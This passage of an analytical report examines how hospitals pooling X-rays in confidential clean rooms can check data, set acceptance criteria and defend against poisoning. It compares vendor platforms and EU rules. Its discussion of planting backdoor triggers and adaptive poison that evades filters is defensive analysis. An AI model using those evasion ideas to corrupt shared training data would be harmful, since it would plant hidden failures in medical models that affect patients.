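The creator of a draft clean room can upload test data and run every computation on that data. Hospital A could upload public X-rays, add a white square and a false label to some, and count how many of the altered images its filter misses before anyone contributes real X-rays. The automatic tests of code proposed later are much weaker because the platform by default runs the code on an empty file, as Decentriq's *Using an Advanced Analytics DCR as a data analyst* explains. This may reveal a typing error, but not whether a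 poison filter works.

### How one contributor could block a filter

Before uploading, each hospital can read all the code already in the clean room and see who may retrieve the results. A participant with no other permissions can do this too, so the hospitals could invite an outside expert to review the filter without giving them any data.

Code proposed after the clean room opens needs approval from an owner of every dataset it reads. A filter that compares films from all five hospitals therefore needs five approvals, including E's. Under Decentriq's *Data owner guide*, any data owner can reject a request but must give a reason. The rejection is final, so the others can only submit a new request, which E could also reject.

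The hospitals can avoid this by including the filter from the start, when E has to accept it or stay out. They can also make the clean room immutable so nobody can add code later, but then they couldn't add a corrected filter if the first one turned out to flag every film from an old scanner.

Microsoft has a similar rule for the analytics version of its clean rooms, which is in limited preview. Every collaborator whose dataset a query uses must approve the query.

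### Error messages on AWS

An error message can reveal the record that caused it. If a script fails because it can't convert "HIV positive" to a number, an ordinary error message would include that phrase. Decentriq disables logs for custom scripts unless the code's author enables them.

AWS redacts database query logs before exporting them. When a type conversion fails, the log gives the error code CAST_INVALID_INPUT and a standard message that a value of one type can't be converted to another, but omits the value. According to AWS's *Understanding redacted logs*, the log also keeps the names of columns read from a table, so an analyst can often narrow down the problem.

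AWS rounds record counts in the logs down to a power of ten, because an exact count could reveal the size of another member's data. A count of 1,342 appears as 1,000, and any count below 100 appears as 0. If a validation query wrote out 31 suspicious rows, the log would show 0, as if nothing had failed. The hospitals would need the query's actual result to know whether any rows had failed.

The logs record exact running times, which help analysts find slow steps but could also carry the kind of hidden timing signal that INTCC doesn't stop. Whoever approves the code would have to check for such signals.

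For machine learning, AWS says that one member supplies the model as a container image, a package of software, and any member can contribute training data. Custom data checks would have to go into that package or into a query that runs before it. In September 2025, AWS introduced error summaries for these models that give the type of error, the message and the line of code where it occurred (AWS, 2025). Members agree beforehand who receives them. AWS's *LogRedactionConfiguration* lists three things members can have the service remove from the summaries: personal information, numbers and patterns the members choose. For jobs that apply a trained model, AWS also lets members choose who receives full logs.

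The machine-learning summaries include the text of error messages, which makes them more useful for repairs than the query logs but also riskier. That text can quote a record, which is why the query logs omit it, and the summaries rely on software to find and redact the sensitive parts. A dishonest model owner could write code that stops with a patient's diagnosis as its error message. The redaction could miss a diagnosis written in words, because it contains no number and may not look like personal information.

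### Row limits on Azure

Microsoft's built-in controls mainly protect privacy. Each contributor lists the columns that queries may read. A query can also have a minimum number of rows for each input and a minimum size for each group in the output.

The minimum for inputs could double as a basic quality check. If the hospitals set it at 20,000 rows, the clean room would reject a query on an upload truncated below that size. But the minimum for groups can hide errors. Suppose a query counts patients by age band and drops any group smaller than 50. If 31 patients are recorded as over 100, the result omits them and nobody learns that the ages need checking. Lowering the minimum would reveal the error, along with small groups of real patients.

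### Checking data before an advertising campaign

The closest documented case of data checks before joint modelling comes from advertising. A publisher, such as a news site, and an advertiser use a Decentriq clean room to find readers who resemble the advertiser's customers. The model that finds them can use reader embeddings. Before joining, the publisher tests its data in a "Datalab", according to Decentriq's *Publisher onboarding guide*.

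The Datalab checks that each dataset has the expected format, that identifiers are of the chosen type, such as hashed email addresses, and that the number of users is consistent across datasets. These checks can take a few hours. The Datalab then calculates statistics, such as how many users each identifier maps to and users' age and gender distribution. Decentriq's *Using a Datalab* presents several of these statistics as a way to "spot anomalies", but a person has to look for the anomalies. Publishers are "strongly advised" to review the statistics with a Decentriq expert.

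The basic result is "SUCCESS" or "FAILED", with details for each dataset. Decentriq gives sample code that stops the process after a failure. Unlike the analytics clean room, the Datalab drops invalid rows by default, and its basic status also confirms that the main tables aren't empty afterwards. A table could lose many rows without becoming empty, so a publisher should also check the row counts in Decentriq's more detailed status.

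The platform can share the statistics with Decentriq's staff if the publisher's settings allow it. It never shares the validation reports, but when validation fails, Decentriq asks customers to paste the report into an email to its support team. Someone at the publisher should check the report for personal data before sending it.

These checks would help a publisher that made a mistake in its export, but would do little against one that invented readers to make its audience look larger, as long as the invented identifiers had the right format and matched across datasets. Decentriq describes the procedure but does not say how many faults it has found. Its guide for data owners illustrates the software with a table called "hospital_data", but does not report a medical project.

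### The platforms compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the companies' descriptions cited above don't answer the question. Most of these pages are undated online manuals.

| Platform | Hardware enclave | Built-in data checks | Custom checks | Who approves the code | Errors and logs | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentriq, analytics | Yes | Type, empty cells, range and uniqueness for tables; none for raw files | Python, R or SQL | One owner of each dataset the code reads | Validation report; script logs off by default | Undated |
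| Decentriq, advertising Datalab | Yes | Format, identifier type, consistent user numbers | Not stated | Not stated | Status, errors, row counts and statistics | Undated |
| Microsoft, Azure | Yes | Permitted columns and minimum row counts | Queries | Every collaborator whose data the query uses | Rejects queries below the minimum; keeps an audit trail | Undated |
| AWS | Not stated | Not stated | Queries, or code packaged with a model | For models, the rule on each table must allow them | Redacted query logs; error summaries for models | Summaries: September 2025; others undated |
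| Databricks | Not stated | Not stated | Notebooks | Every collaborator, except in packaged clean rooms | Not stated | Undated |

Decentriq supplies the fullest set of format checks, but its customers have to write their own rules for comparing fields, finding wrong labels or examining images. None of the four companies describes a ready-made filter for poisoned data in these documents. One may have an undocumented filter or build one for particular customers, so the hospitals should ask before signing a contract. They should also ask which attacks the filter was tested against and how much clean data it removed.

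## Who sets the acceptance criteria

Clean-room software can run a filter and record who approved it, but the hospitals still have to decide how many suspicious films to allow, and each of them could gain or lose from that decision.

### Decisions before the first upload

A party that has already seen some verdicts can argue for whichever rule suits it, so the hospitals should settle at least these points before anyone uploads a film:

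| Decision | Example | Who could gain from a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which checks to run | Format rules, a spectral filter and a trigger test | A poisoner whose films pass all of them |
| Thresholds | Reject a contribution if more than 10% of its labels look wrong | A hospital whose competitor would fail |
| Reference data | 5,000 held-out films chosen by a neutral body | Hospitals whose patients resemble those in the set |
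| Labelling rule | "Pneumonia" means what the radiologist sees on the film | Hospitals that already label this way |
| Treatment of a rejected contribution | One chance to repair it, then deletion | A model owner that keeps the data without paying |
| Access to the finished model | None for a rejected hospital | The remaining hospitals, if they compete with it |
| Changes to the rules | Four of the five hospitals must agree | Whoever can gather the votes |

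If the enclave removes only the flagged films, the pool keeps most of hospital E's good films, but E loses nothing by trying to poison the next pool. Rejecting the whole contribution deters poisoning more strongly, but the pool loses up to 20,000 films, and the harm is greater if the filter is wrong.

The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, a system for reusing health records in research and policy, requires the European Commission to set conditions by 26 March 2027 for temporarily disconnecting participants from the system's cross-border network or excluding them permanently. These must include specific provisions for serious misconduct and repeated infringements.

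### What attestation can enforce

Once the hospitals agree, they can put the checks, the thresholds and a hash of the reference data into the code that attestation measures. A key service like the one in Citadel++ then releases decryption keys only to an enclave with the approved measurement. Suppose the agreed limit is 10% suspicious labels and someone at the model owner changes it to 20%. The measurement changes, the service withholds the keys, and the enclave can't read the films. This protection fails if the enclave loads the limit from an unmeasured file after attestation.

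The key service can also enforce the rule for changing the criteria by accepting a new measurement only if four hospitals have signed it. Security patches change the measurement too, so the hospitals may want a faster procedure for updates that don't change the criteria.

None of this helps to choose the limit, since an enclave that rejected every contribution would produce an equally valid attestation. Gu and colleagues assume that the participants reach a consensus before training. Akkus and colleagues let a dataset's owner decline any check it distrusts and a prospective user turn down a dataset whose result is poor. Checks that an owner has accepted can go into a catalogue for others to use. Letting either side refuse suits one buyer and one seller, but in a pool one refusal affects everyone.

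### The model owner or the contributors

Letting the model owner decide is the quickest arrangement, and federated studies often do this. *Open neuroinformatics infrastructure ecosystem for federated multisite studies* describes a typical case in which the coordinating researcher chooses the inputs, outputs and model, and a data manager at each site has to make the local data fit those choices. The researcher usually sends these requirements separately, for example by email.

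A model's owner wants it to work mainly for the owner's own customers. If those customers are large city hospitals with modern equipment, the owner loses little by excluding X-ray films from portable machines. An owner that pays for each accepted contribution also has a reason to set criteria that are too strict. Contributors may not be able to object. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, the drug company Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its machine-learning tools, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. A company that needs such tools may have to accept the owner's criteria.

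If the contributors decide instead, the number of votes required determines who can abuse the process. Suppose E opposes a trigger test, and hospital A wants to exclude hospital D, its competitor in the same city:

| Who decides | Can E block the test? | Can A get D excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Only by persuading the owner | Only by persuading the owner |
| All five hospitals | Yes, alone | No, because D would refuse |
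| Any three hospitals | With two others | With two others |
| Any four hospitals | With one other | Only if B, C and E all agree |
| Neutral steward | Only by persuading the steward | Only by persuading the steward |
| Regulator | Only by influencing the law or its enforcement | Only by influencing the law or its enforcement |

Requiring every hospital to agree on the criteria protects each one from a rule aimed at it, but limits the pool to checks that the least willing hospital will accept. E could always give a respectable reason for objecting, such as patient privacy.

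The steering groups that run the European Health Data Space's cross-border networks decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a vote of two-thirds of the members, with one vote per country. The hospitals could copy this compromise voting rule, although the steering groups make operational decisions and don't judge individual datasets. With five hospitals, a two-thirds majority would need four votes.

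If votes on the acceptance criteria were weighted by number of records, a free-rider could gain influence by duplicating its records. Giving each contributor one vote avoids this, but an organisation could then get extra votes by joining under several names, so someone has to verify who the contributors are.

### How a threshold can exclude a competitor

A can exclude D without mentioning it. Suppose a trial run flags 5% of the labels at the other four hospitals and 15% at D, which calls a film "pneumonia" only after a positive laboratory test. A limit of 20% would admit everyone, while 10% would exclude only D. A can propose 10% as a sensible quality standard, and B and C may agree because it sounds careful. A's doctors then have a pooled model that D's doctors lack.

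The hospitals can make this harder by choosing the limit before anyone knows who would fail it, using a trial run on public X-rays instead of their own. They can also ask whoever proposes a limit to show that it improves the model. The enclave can train one model with D's X-rays and one without them, then compare the two on held-out data from each hospital's patients. If leaving out D helps nobody, A's argument about quality is weak. The comparison still depends on whose labelling rule the held-out data follows.

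Another defence is to have each hospital name its preferred limit and use the middle value. If the hospitals propose 8%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%, the limit is 12%. If the hospital that proposed 8% asked for 1% instead, the limit would stay at 12%, whereas the average would fall from 13% to 11.6%. Using the middle value keeps one hospital from gaining by exaggerating, but it doesn't protect a hospital that differs from all the others, and D would still fail at 12%.

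### A neutral steward

A steward with no patients of its own has no competitor to exclude, but how the hospitals pay it and who holds it responsible for mistakes may bias it in other ways. If it earns its fee only when the pool goes ahead, it has a reason to be lenient. If it would be blamed for a backdoor but nobody would notice a sound contribution it rejected, it has a reason to be too strict.

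The European Health Data Space gives this role to public health data access bodies. They decide who may use health records, normally within three months of a complete application, and must justify refusals. Approved users work in a "secure processing environment". The regulation restricts access to people named in the permit, requires regular audits and access logs kept for at least a year, and lets users download only non-personal data. It does not specifically require enclaves, and the Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements. Authorised people may inspect the records, so the environment limits who can see the data rather than hiding it from everyone.

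For data quality, the regulation relies first on the organisations that hold the data. They apply a quality and utility label to their own datasets, and must do so if public money supported the collection and processing. The label covers:

- documentation, including the source of the data and the standards used;
- completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness and consistency;
- the holder's procedures for managing quality, including examination for bias;
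- the period and population covered and, where applicable, how representative the sample is;
- how long it takes to add records and provide access;
- changes to the dataset, such as merging it with another.

An access body that has reason to believe a label is inaccurate must assess the dataset and revoke the label if the data do not meet the label's requirements.

This is a reasonable way to handle honest mistakes, because the hospital knows its records best and an outside body can correct it. But it would do little about E's planted films, because E would fill in its own label, the access body would have no obvious reason to doubt it, and none of the items specifically concerns deliberate poisoning.

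An EU project called QUANTUM is still developing the label, according to CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*. *Landscape analysis towards data quality and utility labelling* (2026) examined how European institutions assess their data now, to inform the design. The Commission must set the label's technical specifications by 26 March 2027. Most of the rules on reusing health data, including the duty to label, apply from 26 March 2029.

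The regulation also allows a "trusted health data holder" to assess requests to use its own data and propose an answer, but the access body isn't bound by the proposal. The hospitals could similarly use their expertise to draft the acceptance criteria and leave the final decision to a steward.

### What the AI Act requires

A regulator can set a minimum standard for every pool. *Article 10* of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the intended purpose. It also requires suitable practices for labelling and cleaning the data, checking it for bias and identifying gaps.

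A general duty to ensure data quality sets no numerical limits, so it doesn't settle whether 1% or 7% of wrong labels is acceptable. If a regulator set one limit for X-rays, credit records and job applications, it would probably be wrong for most of them. But without a set limit, the developer has to interpret the duty, and it has an interest in finding its own data good enough.

This article allows the data to meet the required characteristics individually or in combination, so D's films don't have to be representative by themselves. A could not use the article to justify excluding D merely because D's patients are unusual.

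The Act's introductory text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, adds that the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. It also allows developers to use certified services that verify data governance and dataset integrity. This supports having a steward, although a certificate's value would depend on the quality of the checks behind it.

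These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. A pneumonia classifier sold as a medical device would normally fall into the second group. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

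### The recipe agreed by ten drug companies

In MELLODDY, an EU-backed project, ten competing pharmaceutical companies agreed on how to prepare data they wouldn't show one another. They used the data to train a shared model to predict the properties of molecules and their effects in laboratory tests. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the project used federated learning, not an enclave.

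The companies wrote their rules down beforehand. MELLODDY's *Finding the right data preparation recipe* describes the rules as clear enough for each company to produce data of the same quality. The partners also developed shared scripts, called MELLODDY-TUNER, and published them as open source. In one of the project's studies, *Don’t Overweight Weights*, six companies used the scripts on datasets of 100,000 to 2 million compounds each.

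MELLODDY stated in a presentation that the scripts "guarantee uniform processing" while keeping each partner's data private. Processing is uniform only if every company runs the scripts unchanged on its own machines, which attestation could have proved. An enclave could also have compared the companies' compounds with one another. The partners could not do this completely themselves because they treated even the similarity between their molecules as confidential.

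They also had to decide who could do what on the platform. Oldenhof and colleagues report in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the project assigned rights and permissions according to the partners' roles and managed them in a decentralised way.

All ten companies improved their models, according to *MELLODDY* (2023), but the gains were modest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives improvements of 4% and 2% of the distance to a perfect score on the two main measures, so a 4% improvement would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.712. The review also warns that federated learning does not remove differences in terminology or laboratory test design. D's labelling rule is one such difference, and a shared file format wouldn't resolve it.

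The agreement is encouraging evidence for shared format rules. These rules don't require anyone to suspect a partner of cheating, so competitors may find them much easier to accept than a poison filter.

### Published or secret criteria

Publishing the criteria lets every hospital check them for errors, prepare its data properly and contest any rule that seems aimed at it. It also tells E how to design poisoned data that passes. Keeping the criteria secret makes this harder but allows other abuses. For example, a secret rule could reject films with the marks of D's scanner without anyone finding out. Secrecy also conflicts with unanimous approval, since E can't approve a test without reading it.

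How much secrecy helps depends on the check. Hiding a simple brightness limit achieves little if E can keep resubmitting, because E can work out the limit from a few verdicts. A list of suspected triggers is harder to discover.

The hospitals can publish the code and keep only the random seed secret. Suppose the code can generate a million trigger patterns, and the enclave has time to test 50,000 of them on 200 films each, which would take about 25 minutes at the earlier rate. If the 50,000 patterns are public, E can pick one that isn't among them. If the enclave draws them at random after E has committed to its data, E's pattern has a 5% chance of being included, and a similar pattern among those tested may also set off the backdoor. All five hospitals should contribute to the seed, as they would for a random review sample.

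A secret seed does not help if the poison passes the filter under every seed. Qi and colleagues' adaptive poison reduces the separation between poisoned and clean data that several filters rely on, so randomising the details of those filters may make little difference.

The hospitals could instead publish the code and the required accuracy but keep the held-out films secret, so that no contributor can copy them. Everyone then has to trust whoever selected the films.

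The steward can partly address the objection to secrecy by publishing a salted hash of the secret list before the uploads and the list itself after training. The hospitals can then confirm that the steward did not change the list to target one of them, and a rejected hospital can see what it failed. Because the list is then public, the next pool needs a new one.

If the same list must be used for the pool again, an auditor could read it confidentially on the hospitals' behalf. Akkus and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect checks for data owners. The auditor should look for code that leaks records as well as for unfair rules. The auditor would also be an obvious target for E.

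The case for publishing format and consistency rules is strong, because they mainly catch mistakes that contributors want to fix. Secrecy is easier to justify for trigger lists and held-out films, provided an auditor has read them and the pool publishes whatever it doesn't reuse.

### When a filter removes the wrong patients

An overall accuracy test can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose 60 of the pool's 100,000 films show a rare lung disease, and a filter that removes 1% of all films removes 24 of those 60. A random held-out set of 5,000 films contains about three with the disease. If the model trained on the filtered pool gets all three wrong, its measured accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points.

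The available measurements don't cover harm to groups of patients. Li and colleagues measured only average accuracy after removing flagged images, and Abed and colleagues counted how often a filter excluded honest participants. The hospitals would need their own figures, such as the share of films the filter removes for each age group and type of machine, with enough noise added to protect individual patients.

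Some of these figures require sensitive information, such as patients' ethnicity when checking whether a filter removes more patients of one ethnic group. The 2026 regulation lets developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Other parties may not receive or access the protected data. An enclave seems to suit this condition, but the hospitals should ask a lawyer whether uploading encrypted records to a shared enclave counts as transferring them.

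They could also cap removals, for example at 5% of any listed group, but a cap can leave poisoned data in the pool. If hospital B has 300 films from a portable machine and E labels its 200 planted films as portable too, the group has 500 films. The filter can then remove at most 25, so at least 175 planted films would remain. When a group reaches the cap, it is safer to stop the process and have someone investigate than to let the remaining films through automatically.

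A group may also be too small before any filtering. Under the European Health Data Space, patients can opt out of the reuse of their records without giving a reason. If members of one group opt out more often, no filter can restore the missing records.

### An appeal that keeps the data hidden

Suppose the enclave rejects B because its filter flagged the 300 portable films. B can open its own films and see that they are sound, but the others have no reason to take its word for it. Handing over the records, as CalTrain expects, would give up the secrecy that the enclave provides. The hospitals could instead agree on an appeal with these steps:

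1. B asks for a review before a fixed deadline. The enclave has kept B's contribution in encrypted form, along with the network and scores behind the verdict.
2. Attested code recomputes the scores. If the rejection was a calculation error, the appeal ends here.
3. B proposes an explanation that code can test, such as that all the flagged films came from one machine. The steward approves the test, and the enclave checks the machine field and looks for the same pattern in portable films from other hospitals.
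4. The enclave trains the model with and without the disputed films and compares the results on portable films from the other hospitals. It releases only whether B's films helped, made no clear difference or did harm.
5. Someone who did not set the criteria decides, and gives B a reason that contains no other hospital's data.

The other hospitals may have too few portable films to make the fourth step reliable. B could then agree to let one independent radiologist look at a sample in a locked workspace. This would reveal some records, but the exposure would be small. If the enclave draws 59 of the flagged films at random and she finds no fault in any of them, the hospitals can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the flagged films have a fault she would recognise. At 67 seconds per film, the review would take a little over an hour.

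E could use appeals to learn more about the filter, so each contribution should get only one. A fee would discourage frivolous appeals but could also deter a small hospital with a good case. The rules on sensitive data require developers to delete specially protected data used for bias correction once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, so the pool should hear appeals that depend on such data before deleting it.

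The European Health Data Space regulation gives people and organisations a right to complain to a health data access body if its rules on reusing health data have harmed their rights or interests. The body must report its progress and decision. A hospital that lost its quality label could presumably use this right, but the complaint might go to the same body that revoked the label. The regulation leaves other remedies open, including going to court. A private pool would have to write an equivalent right into its contract and name someone outside the pool to hear complaints.
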